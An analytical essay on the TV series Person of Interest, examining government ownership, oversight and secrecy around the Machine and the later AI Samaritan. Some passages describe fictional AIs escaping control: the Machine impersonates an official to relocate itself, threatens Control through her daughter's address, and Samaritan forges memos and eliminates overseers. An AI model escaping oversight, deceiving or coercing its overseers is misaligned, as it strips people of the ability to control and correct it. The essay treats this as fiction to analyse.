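# The state as owner of a secret AI in Person of Interest: Northern Lights and Control

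## The Machine and what the government receives from it

*Person of Interest* is an American television drama that ran on CBS from September 2011 to June 2016, with 103 episodes over five seasons. Jonathan Nolan created the series and ran it with Greg Plageman. For much of its run, it was a crime procedural with one science-fiction premise. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government secretly acquires an artificial intelligence called the Machine, which analyzes surveillance data and predicts planned acts of violence.

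Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer, built the Machine. Nathan Ingram (Brett Cullen), his friend since their student days at MIT, dealt with the government on behalf of their company, IFT. The government wants only warnings of terrorism. Finch also learns of ordinary murders through a hidden channel. In the first episode, he hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA officer whom the government believes dead, to prevent them. Most episodes follow one of these cases.

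Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) kills terrorists for the government, acting on the Machine's output without knowing that the Machine exists. Root (Amy Acker), a hacker, knows about the Machine and wants to find it and set it free.

### From surveillance feeds to a Social Security number

In Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 1x01 “Pilot”*, a fan transcript, Finch tells Reese that after the attacks the government "gave itself the power to read every email" and listen to every cell phone, but had nothing that could sort through it all and pick out the terrorists in time. He says the public wanted to be protected but did not want to know how, so the government kept the system secret once it finally had one that worked.

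Later episodes give the dates of the Machine's history. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, which fans compiled episode by episode, lists three real surveillance programs that preceded Finch's and failed in the story: Trailblazer, Total Information Awareness and Stellar Wind. Finch first switched on the final version for testing on January 1, 2002, and it officially went online in February 2005. Denton Weeks, then a deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had commissioned it. Alicia Corwin, of the National Security Council, was Ingram's government contact. IFT sold the finished Machine to the government for one dollar and in July 2009 shipped it to the Hanford Nuclear Reservation via Des Moines and Salt Lake City.

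The government paid a dollar for less than full custody of the Machine, if custody means possession together with the practical power to direct an AI, limit it or switch it off. It held the hardware but could not ask the Machine questions or tell it whom to watch. It received a stream of output that the Machine produced from camera footage.

The Machine receives data from the NSA and foreign bodies such as Interpol, along with video footage, phone calls, GPS positions, electronic payments, email and social media. It uses this data to identify people and work out which of them are involved in planned violence, then sorts its findings into two lists. Under Finch's test in the pilot, events that would cause massive loss of life are relevant, and everything else, including an ordinary premeditated murder, is irrelevant. The Machine erases the irrelevant list at midnight. For each relevant case,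 it passes the government a Social Security number without the supporting evidence.

In the pilot, Finch says only that relevant information goes to the NSA or the FBI. "No Good Deed" (1.22) explains how it gets there. The Machine inserts the number into reports that the agencies' own staff are already writing, without marking where it came from. Most people who read these reports assume that another intelligence agency supplied the number, and some call the source "Research", according to Person of Interest Wiki. The episode follows Henry Peck, an NSA analyst who works on terrorism intelligence in a top-secret facility but has not been told about the Machine. He notices identities in his reports that he did not put there, and investigates until he concludes that the government has built the Machine.

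In the series, agents of the Intelligence Support Activity (ISA), a real Army intelligence unit, then act on the number. They work in pairs, one in the field and one on surveillance and computers. They identify the person, uncover the plot, and commonly kill everyone in it. The arrangement serves its purpose. Person of Interest Wiki's *Sameen Shaw* describes a mission in which Shaw stops a terrorist near a school in Georgetown, saving the children of a presidential adviser, among others, without anyone nearby learning that there had been a threat.

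### Why Finch sealed the system

In the pilot, Finch tells Reese that they get only nine digits because he would lose access if anyone found out. This explanation applies to his own back door, the hidden channel that gives him the irrelevant numbers, where a longer message would be easier for the government to detect. (Finch also says he built the back door himself, but later episodes revise this. Ingram added it without Finch's knowledge before the 2009 handover, and Finch suspended it when he found it in September 2010. He turned it back on the night after Ingram died and discovered that the Machine had classed Ingram's own case as irrelevant.) The government also receives only a number, but that is because of how Finch designed the Machine as a whole.

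Nobody can search the Machine or read its reasoning. It repairs and updates itself, so no technician needs to open it. Finch allowed no remote access, because a hacker could use it to take control. He designed the code so that it can be changed only by someone at the hardware or in response to a cyber-attack. Every night the Machine deletes its memory and rebuilds itself 1.618 seconds later, keeping its core code and the relevant numbers.

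Some of these precautions are meant to restrain the Machine itself. According to Person of Interest Wiki, Finch went through 43 versions during development, and all but one tried to escape, to kill him or to kill other versions. He settled on the nightly deletion in 2006, over Ingram's objection that it was cruel, because he thought a Machine free to grow past its original code was a risk to humanity's existence. The seal therefore serves both to keep officials out and to keep the Machine within bounds, and the series does not always separate these purposes. The first is the one that concerns the state as owner.

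In October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's PRISM program, an interviewer asked Nolan why the Machine works as it does. In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, he readily admits that a bare Social Security number is a good way to launch a story. But he says much of the mechanism came from Admiral John Poindexter and Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program that set out after 9/11 to find terrorists by mining data on everyone, until Congress cut off its money in 2003. Nolan calls it the great-granddaddy of PRISM. The program was the writers' real-world model, and it also appears in the story as one of the failures that made the Machine necessary.

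Nolan then says the writers asked themselves how someone who built such a thing conscientiously could be sure that officials would not use it to eliminate political rivals or to sort Americans by their political leanings. The simplest answer they found was to make the Machine a black box that takes in all the data and "spits out the right answers" without anyone looking inside. He compares it to Gmail, where people accept that a machine scans their mail to choose advertisements because Google promises that no human being will read it.

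The comparison explains the privacy half of the design well. It is weaker on the other half because a badly chosen number, unlike a badly chosen advertisement, can get someone shot. The design therefore depends on the numbers being right. The series mostly treats the Machine as reliable in this respect, and Finch tells Reese in the pilot that his information is incomplete but never wrong. It does not treat the people who handle the numbers after the Machine as equally reliable, and an episode in the second season focuses on them.

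### "Relevance" and the killing of Daniel Aquino

"Relevance" (2.16), which Nolan directed and co-wrote with Amanda Segel, aired in February 2013. Finch and Reese have only a small part in the episode, which follows Shaw and her partner, Michael Cole, who do for the government what Reese and Finch do on their own. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2013) quotes the line that begins their assignments, "Control called. We got another number." Control is the title of the official who runs the program, and neither agent has met her. Their handler, Wilson, passes on the numbers and says they come from Research, which the agents take to mean prisoners under interrogation at Guantanamo Bay. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest delivers one of the best hours of TV* quotes Shaw as saying that the numbers come "from a dark room where they hurt people badly," and she does not care to know more.

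In Berlin the system works as intended. A number leads Shaw and Cole to a cell building a dirty bomb, and Shaw kills its members and blows up the apartment to cover her tracks. Cole, however, has been re-examining an earlier job, in which Shaw, on Control's orders, shot an engineer named Daniel Aquino, who protested that there had been a mistake. The case against Aquino was a payment supposedly from Hezbollah, but Cole has traced the money to the US government. He has asked for an internal investigation. While they wait outside the apartment of their next target, James Mercer, he asks Shaw whether Research might sometimes be wrong, and she doesn't think so.

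Mercer's apartment is a trap. On his computer they find emails that contain their own names, and seconds later gunmen open fire. Cole dies shielding Shaw. She escapes with a bullet in her, having also shot Reese, who had come to help, and arranges to meet Veronica Sinclair, a CIA analyst who had worked with Cole. The woman who turns up is Root. She tells Shaw that the ISA covered up the source of the payment, and that Aquino had built the facility that houses the Machine. Then she ties Shaw to a chair, because she wants the name of the man who hired him. (*Person of Interest: God Mode*, a recap on the discussion site MetaFilter, gives the name from a later episode: Lawrence Szilard.)

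So Aquino was a government contractor, and the government killed him for what he knew, as it killed others who had worked on the Machine. Shaw eventually gets her meeting, but with Control's deputy, the Special Counsel, instead of Control. She hands him Cole's evidence and shoots Wilson. The Special Counsel lets her walk away, but his enforcer, Hersh, injects her with poison in the street. She survives because Finch's people reach her with an antidote.

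The fan record suggests, though only weakly, that Aquino's number came from the Machine. Person of Interest Wiki lists him among the relevant numbers that the Machine produced, and the episode opens on the Machine's display, where the word "relevant" appears in red over images that end on his death. But the display shows only that the Machine filed the killing with the government's counterterrorism work, where an ISA operation would belong whoever had ordered it. The wiki's list also includes James Mercer, whose number Wilson used to send two agents into an ambush. It seems to include every number the agents received, on the assumption that the Machine issued them all, which Cole had begun to doubt.

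Some evidence suggests, however, that Aquino's number did not come from the Machine. A relevant number is supposed to mean a threat of mass killing, and nothing in the accounts of the episode suggests that Aquino threatened anyone. If the Machine had foreseen his murder, his number would have belonged on the irrelevant list, since one man's death does not meet Finch's test. His superiors had a motive to kill him and controlled the channel through which Shaw and Cole got their orders. It seems more likely that they chose his number themselves and passed it off as coming from Research. But the recaps describe only Control's order, so the number's origin remains uncertain.

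The Machine gives out only numbers, so it cannot have been the source of the story linking Aquino to Hezbollah. People in the program added that story, which made killing him look like counterterrorism to the agents who did it.

### What the seal does and does not control

The design protects fairly well against the danger that Nolan named. An official cannot ask the Machine which senators have been meeting a certain lawyer, or type in a rival's name and get back a life history. Since the Machine wipes its memory every night, no archive of its findings builds up for a later administration to search. But by Finch's account, the government was already collecting emails and phone calls before he wrote any code. Sealing the Machine denies officials the one tool that could make sense of that data, but does not affect the collection itself.

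Aquino's case exposes a weakness on the output side. A number comes without evidence, so the agent who receives it cannot check whether it came from the Machine or Control invented it. Cole found the discrepancy only by going outside the channel and tracing the money. The seal is only partly to blame, since a number could conceivably carry some proof of its origin without disclosing anything about anybody's private life. In the series, the government rules that out by hiding the Machine from its own agents, who believe that their orders come from an interrogation room at Guantanamo and so cannot ask for proof that a number came from the Machine.

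The government can also misread a genuine number, because the sealed Machine doesn't explain why it issued it. In "4C" (3.13), the Machine issues the number of Owen Matthews, whom the ISA had set up in an illegal business in return for 30 percent of his profits. Matthews is about to testify. The ISA takes his number as a warning that his testimony would embarrass the country, and puts one of its killers on his flight. The Machine had in fact detected an assassin's plan to kill Matthews by crashing the plane with everyone aboard. According to Person of Interest Wiki, Finch comments that he built the Machine to prevent national tragedies, not national embarrassments. Since the nine-digit number couldn't convey the difference, the ISA interpreted it according to its own interests, and the Machine had to steer Reese onto the plane to save the passengers.

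The seal also does not limit what happens to the person once the number has arrived. Like Shaw and Cole, Finch and Reese work from a nine-digit number, and in the pilot they misread it. They spend most of the episode protecting a prosecutor, Diane Hansen, who turns out to be running the ring of corrupt police officers that they thought was hunting her. The error does no lasting damage because they usually watch before they act, and Reese is still watching when Hansen gives herself away. Shaw's orders left no time to watch Aquino first, and Finch's design did not require it.

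The Machine detected the plot against Shaw and Cole and sent both their numbers to Finch through the back door that Ingram had hidden from the government. Under the rule Finch had written for the official channel, two agents targeted for murder by their own superiors were irrelevant, and the Machine would have erased their numbers at midnight.

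## The secret program, Control and the failure of oversight

Northern Lights is the code name of the secret program that receives the Machine's numbers and acts on them. Its people come from the NSA, the CIA and the ISA, according to the fan-written site TV Tropes.

### From the field agents to Control

Shaw and Cole are at the bottom of the chain of command, below their handler, Wilson. Hersh (Boris McGiver), who once belonged to the ISA and trained Shaw, does the jobs that the program hides from its ordinary teams, including killing employees who try to leave. In the second season he answers to Special Counsel (Jay O. Sanders), who directs field operations and is never named. Special Counsel publicly heads the Office of Special Counsel, a real federal agency that protects government whistleblowers, so an employee who reported doubts about Northern Lights there would have been reporting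 them to one of the people who ran it. When Henry Peck, the NSA analyst who had worked out that the Machine existed, tried to expose it, Special Counsel sent a squad to kill him.

Control outranks them all. In "God Mode" (2.22) viewers see only her gloved hand and hear someone call her "Ma'am". Her title comes from John le Carré's spy novels, in which the head of an intelligence service is called Control. She first appears in person in "Lethe" (3.11), posing as Diane, the wife looking after Arthur Claypool. Claypool, an MIT friend of Finch's who is dying of a brain tumor, once built another AI, Samaritan, for the government, and Finch and Shaw are protecting him. The disguise fools even Finch, who was at the real Diane's wedding. When Claypool remembers that his wife is dead, Control points a gun at Finch and demands an AI, either his or Claypool's.

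Camryn Manheim plays Control as a brisk official who has a daughter and uses a low-ranking government job as her cover. The reviewer at Doux Reviews (2014) wondered whether anyone else found her "not that scary". TV Tropes credits Control with insisting that her agents confirm a target is a genuine threat before they kill. That may be true of her later clashes with Decima, the private company that takes over Samaritan, but it fits badly with the killing of Daniel Aquino, the engineer whom Shaw shot on Control's orders.

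Her ordinariness fits what the makers said they intended. In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, an interview from January 2014, Plageman says the writers imagined Washington officials whose day jobs are only part of what they do. "They call it a black budget for a reason," he adds, referring to money that a government spends on secret programs without publishing the details. He describes Hersh and the others as a small group, "not really rogue", and promises that the season will show how far their work is officially sanctioned. At least one senator and one White House aide turn out to know about the program, though Control runs it.

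### Killing to keep the secret

Lawrence Szilard led the project to reassemble the Machine after IFT handed it over. In "God Mode", Root and Finch find him in a park. He says the government gave him the specifications for a nuclear storage facility and the help of the Army Corps of Engineers, and that he put up a building in plain sight with enough power for 50,000 people. His colleagues on the project have all died suspiciously over the past two years, and he believes he is the last one left. He has just agreed to help Root free the Machine when Hersh's sniper kills him.

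Northern Lights kills people who could expose it, whether or not they have talked, whereas governments ordinarily rely on security clearances and the threat of prison to keep such people quiet. Szilard had not gone to the press, and nothing in the accounts of "Relevance" suggests that Aquino had either.

The counterterrorism program silences Nathan Ingram by carrying out an attack it had already stopped. In the episode's flashbacks to September 2010, Ingram arranges to meet a reporter at a ferry terminal and tell the story of the Machine. Hersh, meanwhile, has a terrorist named Asif in custody, who admits under interrogation that he planned to blow himself up in a van full of explosives. Hersh shoots the translator, sedates Asif and drives him to the dock in his own van with the bomb still in the back. He ties Asif's hands to the steering wheel, wakes him, congratulates him on completing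 his mission and walks away. The explosion destroys the ferry, kills Ingram and leaves Finch with a limp for the rest of the series.

The program treats its own agents much the same way. In "RAM" (3.16), set partly in 2010, Control traces a stolen laptop with information about the Machine to China. She has Reese and his CIA partner, Kara Stanton, sent to find it, and arranges for them to be killed there and the laptop destroyed. Both survive, and Reese ends up working for Finch. Stanton goes to work for John Greer, the head of Decima, and plants a computer virus on the Defense Department's network. That virus leads to the government losing the Machine.

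### The Machine moves itself

The virus overwhelms the Machine with false data until it has to restart. Finch had expected that someone would eventually attack the Machine, and had made sure that any attacker would start from code he had written. He had hidden a second virus in that code, which let the Machine protect itself. He explains in "God Mode" that he had realized too late that he had given the Machine to the wrong people.

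When Root and Finch reach the vault at the nuclear facility, with Reese and Shaw close behind, they find only a caretaker at a table and some leftover wiring. The caretaker says that Special Counsel telephoned to order the Machine moved, but the caller was actually the Machine, impersonating him. Over five weeks, workers shipped it out one node at a time so that it never stopped running, and the caretaker does not know where the nodes went. In the fourth season, it turns out to be running in the national power grid, in boxes installed by employees of a company it had set up. The impersonation suited Northern Lights because the program runs on telephoned orders from superiors whose names its staff may never learn, and it discourages questions.

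Special Counsel arrives and protests that the country is now defenseless. Finch replies that the Machine controls itself and will go on sending numbers if it wants to. Special Counsel offers him anything he likes to get it back or build another, and Finch reminds him that the government also gave its word to Ingram. After Finch's group has gone, Control telephones and speaks to Hersh, who says he will seal the room. Hersh shoots the caretaker and his own men. Special Counsel sees what is coming, says "Fair enough", and is killed too. According to TV Tropes, Special Counsel had also pointed out that Ingram could have helped them recover the Machine if he were still alive.

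Several days later, Hersh tells Control that Research, meaning the Machine, is back in contact and has delivered a number. She tells him to form a team. The program looks unchanged from the outside, but the government has lost possession of the hardware, the only part of custody it had. It can no longer find the Machine or switch it off, and it receives numbers because the Machine chooses to send them.

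### Control questions Root

At the start of "Aletheia" (3.12), Control tells Finch that she fears the Machine will stop providing intelligence and demands to know where it is, according to Nice Girls TV's *PERSON OF INTEREST RECAP*. Root bursts in and frees Finch, Claypool and Shaw, but Hersh shoots and captures Root, which gives Control a prisoner who talks to the Machine.

In MetaFilter's recap, Control interrogates Root by injecting her with a tranquilizer, then an amphetamine. She says she will keep alternating them until Root tells her how to reach the Machine or Root's heart gives out. Root eventually says that she is the Machine's interface and needs a phone to hear it. Control has put her own phone on the table, and to break the connection she removes a small bone from Root's right ear without anesthetic, which leaves Root deaf on that side.

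The phone on the table has been relaying Morse code all along, at a pitch too high for most older people to hear. The signal includes a reading of Control's fear, based on her heart rate and breathing, and the medical history of a badly repaired knee. Root, who has also stolen a blade, gets loose and holds it to Control's head. Speaking for the Machine, she tells Control, "I don't belong to anyone anymore. You, however, are mine."

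In TV Tropes' *Recap* of the scene, the Machine then tells Control that the only thing she loves lives at a specific street address in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The site takes this to mean her daughter. The Machine says it guards this address just as it guards Control, and orders her not to question its judgment or pursue its agents. The promise of protection also works as a threat, since it shows that the Machine knows the address. When Control asks what it wants, it answers, "To save you."

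The Machine keeps sending Control numbers after this. In Gizmodo's interview, Nolan compares this to the CIA in 1959, when one group was working to assassinate Fidel Castro while another down the hall was courting him. He imagines that the Machine can maintain a different relationship with each person it deals with. It can refuse to belong to Control and still warn her about bombs, though she has no power over either decision.

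### Senator Garrison, the White House and the press

If the government cannot control the Machine, other parts of the government might still oversee the people who use it. The series offers several possible overseers, most prominently Ross Garrison (John Doman), a US senator attached to Northern Lights since 2008. In "Most Likely To..." (3.19), he comes to Control's office to ask about the murder of Leona Wainwright, who managed government security clearances. Control tells him that Vigilance, the armed anti-surveillance group led by Peter Collier, was behind it, and that he should leave the "heavy lifting" to her.

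Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Is Making Political Science Fiction Relevant Again* describes an argument in which Control reminds Senator Garrison that his job depends on accurate intelligence from the Machine. A senator who questions the program has to consider what would happen to him if he stopped it and an attack followed. At Vigilance's trial, Garrison protests, "Damn thing was up and running when I was read in!" This is an excuse, but it also describes a real weakness in his position, because others had already decided to build the Machine and hide it. The series never shows him using his six years with the program to limit it.

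The secret gets out after Vigilance steals documents from the FBI. Collier finds the name "Northern Lights" in a list of staff and sends the files around the world. Doux Reviews compares the scenes that follow, including Garrison's unconvincing denial, with the coverage of PRISM the summer before. Gizmodo notes that the resemblance is limited, because reporters spent months checking Edward Snowden's documents, while those in the show ask a few half-hearted questions at a press conference and Garrison brushes them off. Gizmodo suggests that the reporters may take these leaks less seriously because they come from people whom the authorities call privacy terrorists.

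Garrison goes back to Control and tells her they have a problem. Summaries of the episode differ on whether he orders or only advises her to close the program. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Ross Garrison*, he advises it, warns her that she is in danger herself, and leaves the decision to her. She objects that the country will be unprotected, then gives the order by telephone and shreds the file on Collier. Control closes the program because it is no longer secret, and closing it makes the denials easier to maintain. Nobody has found it unlawful or asked about Ingram or Szilard.

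The Machine keeps running after the shutdown. The only power officials still had over it was to ignore its numbers, and they have now done so. As a reader of Doux Reviews wrote, the government "is no longer taking the Machine's calls." The Machine registers that its primary operations are compromised and sends the relevant numbers to Root, a fugitive, who takes over the defense of the country.

The White House appears three episodes later, in "A House Divided" (3.22), through Manuel Rivera, a presidential aide who has been managing the political damage. He says the President will not risk the scandal of another surveillance program. This is a stronger restraint than any Garrison provides, but it rests on fear of exposure, and Rivera agrees to reconsider once Control gives him a file on what Vigilance is planning.

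In October 2013, six months before the leak aired, Nolan talked about scandal as a remedy in an interview with Smithsonian magazine. He said of checks and balances in general that "you need a scandal, you need something to prompt this self-policing." He said it would have been some consolation if Snowden's disclosures had led to an aggressive debate in Congress, but he saw both parties "in lockstep" behind the president. When Plageman asked whether he was calling the FISA court a joke, Nolan answered, "If it is a joke, it's a joke on all of us." The court meets in secret to approve national-security surveillance.

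The series is pessimistic about oversight. When Northern Lights becomes a scandal, the officials concerned deny everything, close the program and start looking for a replacement that they can deny more easily. In the series finale, Garrison finally faces a committee after a virus has destroyed Samaritan and damaged infrastructure around the world. He blames the Chinese, but the committee knows that his own program was responsible. He tells its members that this no longer matters because Northern Lights is defunct and its staff have gone to other jobs.

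### The arguments for and against secrecy

Control argues for secrecy to Rivera in the same meeting, and what she tells him is true within the story. She describes his children's school and says that Northern Lights stopped a terrorist attack near it a year earlier (apparently Shaw's mission in Georgetown). When he says he would have heard about it, she answers that the program could not advertise what it did, and that people are free to object to it because it protects them.

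Secrecy also has a practical purpose, and the case for it doesn't rest only on Control's word. People who know about the Machine learn how to avoid it. Alicia Corwin, Ingram's old government contact, moved to the National Radio Quiet Zone, where there are few wireless signals for it to pick up. Hersh shoots out a hotel camera so that the Machine cannot warn Root he is coming. By "A House Divided", Root says that both Decima and Vigilance are trying to blind it. A terrorist cell could do the same if it learned about the Machine from public reports. TV Tropes goes further and argues that events prove Control right about leaks, since Collier, whom she never managed to kill, exposed the program and ended it.

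The deaths on the ferry count against this. The people running the program had come to value the secret more than the lives it was supposed to protect, and nobody was in a position to object. The killings also harmed the program, because they turned Shaw into an opponent, sent Stanton to Decima and ensured that Finch would refuse to help when the Machine disappeared.

Collier's own history shows another kind of harm: an innocent explanation can go unheard when the accused does not know what he has to explain. In 2010, when Collier's name was Peter Brandt, FBI agents arrested his brother Jesse on a national security warrant and would not say what the charges were. The evidence was surveillance photographs of Jesse with a man named Aziz, whose cousin belonged to a terrorist group. A prosecutor assured Brandt that surveillance doesn't lie. The photographs were genuine, but Jesse was Aziz's sponsor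 in Alcoholics Anonymous. Jesse killed himself in jail before anyone established this. The recaps don't connect his arrest with the Machine, so it cannot count as an error of Northern Lights.

These arguments are partly about different secrets. Keeping terrorists ignorant of the Machine is a good reason not to publish how it works, and perhaps not to admit that it exists. It does not explain why the program's own agents believed a false story about Research, or why no court or independent investigator could examine a killing afterward in private. Control might reply that every extra person who knows is another possible leak. The series partly supports her, since Ingram, Peck and Corwin all turned against the program from inside, but each did so because of what they had learned about it.

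### Vigilance's trial

Northern Lights gets its only hearing in "Deus Ex Machina" (3.23), the third-season finale. Vigilance blacks out New York, kidnaps Finch, Greer, Garrison, Rivera and Control, and puts the US government on trial before cameras. Collier wants it to look like a proper trial. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Finale Recap* (2014) notes that he assigns the defendants a lawyer and brings in jurors, whom he has also captured. Doux Reviews finds Collier's talk of fairness hard to accept because he is holding the jury at gunpoint.

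Rivera is called first and refuses to cooperate, and Collier shoots him dead. Garrison pleads ignorance and then points to Control. Control says that as a sworn officer she can "neither confirm nor deny" anything, and that she will give the same answer until Collier pulls the trigger.

When Control does defend herself, she talks about September 11. She was inside the Pentagon when Flight 77 hit it, and she carried out the wounded and covered bodies. She says that her daily work ever since has been to have the attackers shot, along with anybody who hopes to repeat what they did. She admits to tapping a few phone calls and reading a few emails, which she treats as minor by comparison. She tells Collier that he has "broken just as many laws" and that she at least never wrapped herself in the flag. The Doux reviewer reasonably suggests that the first half of her speech did exactly that. The speech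 also answers only the charge of surveillance and leaves out the engineers, the ferry and her own agents. Those would support a more serious charge, but Collier doesn't know enough to bring it.

Control shows some courage when, asked who built the Machine, she looks at Finch and says she doesn't know. The jury finds her guilty, and Collier is about to execute her when Finch stands up and says that he built it. He offers to testify if Collier lets the others go. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*, he says that the Machine had stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives by the time the government took it over, but he cannot say how many it has saved since. Control elsewhere claims that more than 800 attacks were prevented, a figure that no one outside the program could check. Asked whether building the Machine was right, Finch says he doesn't know,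 though he had been sure earlier in the series.

This is the closest anyone comes to a public account of Northern Lights, but the public never hears it. Decima's gunmen break up the trial, and Greer tells Collier that the worldwide broadcast had an audience of one. Decima had diverted the signal and made it look as if millions were watching. Greer then reveals that he created Vigilance and sent the anonymous messages that recruited Collier after his brother's death. This twist, which Nolan thought of, according to the wiki, also changes the meaning of the earlier leak. Collier believed he was holding the government to account when he exposed Northern Lights, but he was also removing the main competitor to Greer's AI.

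TV Tropes quotes Greer as saying that "Gods are not easily born" and that he "needed a devil" to bring his into being. His men have put a bomb in the courthouse basement, wired to go off when the power returns. Hersh finds it and dies trying to defuse it. Greer's lieutenant shoots Collier, and Garrison, who believes Vigilance set the bomb, agrees to give Samaritan the government's surveillance feeds.

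## The government's turn to Samaritan and the question of who should be in charge

Samaritan, the AI that replaces the Machine, also began as a government project. In "Lethe" (3.11), Arthur Claypool recalls building it for the NSA. It was meant to search a huge database for signs of terrorism and suggest countermeasures, whereas the Machine gives only a number. It could also upgrade itself. Claypool went through 360,000 versions before one survived, according to the Person of Interest Wiki, and the next day officials came to destroy his work. They said they were protecting civil liberties, but their real reason was that they now knew the Machine would work. This happened in 2005, the year the Machine went online.

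The government once had two AIs to choose from, Samaritan and the Machine, and it kept the Machine, which nobody could question. It probably did so because it needed only one system and Finch's worked, not because nobody could question it.

Claypool secretly kept Samaritan's core code on two backup drives in a safe-deposit box. In "Aletheia" (3.12), Finch persuades Claypool to destroy the drives while Vigilance attacks the bank. But the bank manager locked in the vault with them is an impostor who has already swapped the drives for replicas. She takes the real ones to John Greer, who shoots her. Over the next few episodes, Decima also acquires an advanced chip that the NSA was testing and six generators that had gone missing in Iraq. By April 2014 Greer has a private AI that started as government code, but he still needs the government's surveillance feeds to run it at full strength.

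### Whether to kill a congressman

In "Death Benefit" (3.20), Greer meets Senator Garrison in a Washington art museum and offers him an AI that, unlike the Machine, will do what the government tells it. Garrison says a new surveillance system would be too controversial so soon after the Northern Lights leak. Greer assures him he can eliminate any opposition.

Meanwhile the Machine sends Finch the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who chairs the House Rules Committee and has spoken against government surveillance. Finch and Reese assume that someone wants to kill him. Reese fires several shots near McCourt to qualify him for Secret Service protection, then joins his guards under a false identity. After several gunfights with Decima's men, they check a captured gunman's phone and find that he was ordered to protect McCourt. The congressman has agreed to fast-track a bill that gives Decima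 the feeds, and Decima has been paying him in stock tips. Since only Finch and Reese are endangering McCourt, they conclude that the Machine gave them his number because it wants him dead.

Finch tries to talk McCourt out of the deal and then to bribe him. According to Person of Interest Wiki, McCourt refuses because he thinks the government is untrustworthy and Decima is the best choice to run the system. He expects people to be happy with the protection once the controversy dies down. Reese is ready to shoot him, and reminds Finch that the government has been killing relevant numbers all along and that friends have died when the team failed to act. Shaw says she has come to like saving lives, and that the best way to do it is to trust the Machine, even now. Finch replies that McCourt is corrupt but not a terrorist, and that he didn't create the Machine to kill. They leave McCourt alive,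 and he phones Garrison to promise that the bill will pass his committee.

Root later supports their reading of the number when she tells the others that their mission changed from stopping Samaritan to surviving it once they had spared McCourt. But killing him might not have been enough, since Greer could have bribed somebody else. Finch's refusal seems harmful in hindsight, but the team had only a number and their own guess at what it meant. They did at least know what McCourt had done because they had questioned him, whereas Shaw knew only what Control's people had told her about Daniel Aquino.

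### The terms Garrison accepts

Garrison first gives Decima the NSA's feeds for New York City for 24 hours, and Greer promises him a terrorist in return. In "Beta" (3.21), Garrison visits Decima's warehouse, where a technician shows him a list of probable terrorists, each tracked by GPS. With minutes left, he watches one of them being captured. Greer's first order to Samaritan was to find Finch, and he has been using the same feeds for that search. When Samaritan can't find Finch, it identifies his fiancée, Grace Hendricks. Decima kidnaps her and trades her for him.

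In "A House Divided" (3.22), Garrison says the government is willing to buy Samaritan, but Greer won't sell. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Decima will keep control and supply the government with information. Garrison balks at giving Decima the feeds and then buying back the results. Greer answers that the government will get its information quickly and cleanly, and will have plausible deniability because Decima can take the blame for any civil liberties scandal.

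Two episodes earlier, Greer had said that Samaritan would obey the government. Now he says it will obey Decima, and later in the same episode he tells Finch that he has no intention of controlling it. Garrison hears only the first two versions. Control is appalled that Garrison wants her to help Greer, but she lobbies the White House for Samaritan after seeing its intelligence on Vigilance. Garrison gives his final approval after the building where the trial was held is bombed, an attack he blames on Vigilance. Once Samaritan is running, it asks Greer for instructions, and he asks it for its commands.

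| | The Machine | Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware | The government, until the Machine moves itself | Decima |
| Who can see inside | Nobody, by Finch's design | Decima can question it; officials see what Decima passes on |
| Who sets the goals | Finch, before the handover | Greer at first, then Samaritan itself |
| Who can switch it off | The government, while it holds the hardware | Decima; officials can only try cutting the feeds |

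Garrison describes Samaritan to Control as an "open system". That openness lets Greer use it to find a private enemy, the kind of abuse that Finch sealed the Machine to prevent. Even Decima doesn't know that Root has hidden seven servers among Samaritan's own, which make it ignore her, Finch, Reese, Shaw and three hackers who helped them.

The feeds give officials some leverage, at least early on, because Samaritan needs them to operate fully. But to use that leverage, Garrison would have to go without Samaritan's warnings, and he agreed to Greer's terms because he was unwilling to do that.

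### Control loses her program

Early in the fourth season, Garrison is pleased that Samaritan has stopped threats. Person of Interest Wiki notes that he also asks Greer who is accountable for Samaritan, now that Decima apparently no longer exists. After the meeting, Greer considers having Garrison killed, and Samaritan answers, "Not yet."

Control still directs the agents who act on the numbers, which now come from Samaritan. In "Control-Alt-Delete" (4.12), they kill three suspected terrorists in Detroit while a fourth, Yasin Said, escapes. She asks to see what is on his computer, and Samaritan denies her access. Garrison tells Greer to let her look, but when Greer threatens to cut off Samaritan's information, Garrison makes her back down. She sends two agents after the laptop anyway, and it bursts into flames as they report what is on it. Then Samaritan's spokesman, Travers, reassigns her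 agents without asking her. According to Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan had placed 141 of its own people inside the Pentagon, where she works.

Control personally goes after Said, but Reese and Root capture Control on the way. They want to know what happened to Shaw, who disappeared after a gunfight at the New York Stock Exchange. Control seems not to have heard of the gunfight. In TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 12*, Finch argues that she isn't really in control of anything and is just cleaning up after Samaritan.

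Control escapes and finds Said in a cabin outside Toronto. He says that an unknown benefactor hired his friends as programmers and that he does not know what was on the drive. If he is telling the truth, Samaritan was probably the benefactor and was killing people who had worked for it, much as Northern Lights had killed the engineers who housed the Machine. Control has good reason to believe him by now, but shoots him. Afterward she visits the Stock Exchange, where signs of a cleanup suggest that Finch was right.

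By "YHWH" (4.22), Control is trying to stop what she thinks is a terrorist attack planned by Greer in Washington. Samaritan has forged a memo in her name, and a raid on a house turns up a propane tank, with several others missing. She had once tortured Root to get hold of the Machine, but now she tells Garrison that it never lied to them and that she wants it back. Garrison says that Samaritan is the better system and threatens to replace her.

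She uses the meeting to clone his phone, tracks Greer to Fort Meade, the Army base where the NSA has its headquarters, and holds him at gunpoint. Something he says convinces her that the target is the Supreme Court, which is about to hear a surveillance case. She sends her agent Devon Grice to evacuate the building, but there is no bomb. Greer explains that Samaritan was testing her loyalty and she has failed. His men take her away and kill Grice. Both are victims of the Correction, Samaritan's removal of people it considers a threat to its operations. Control doesn't appear again, and the series leaves her fate open.

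Control's suspicion was wrong, but she did what a security official should do when she believes someone is about to blow up a court. Samaritan counted this against her because it wanted officials who would leave it alone.

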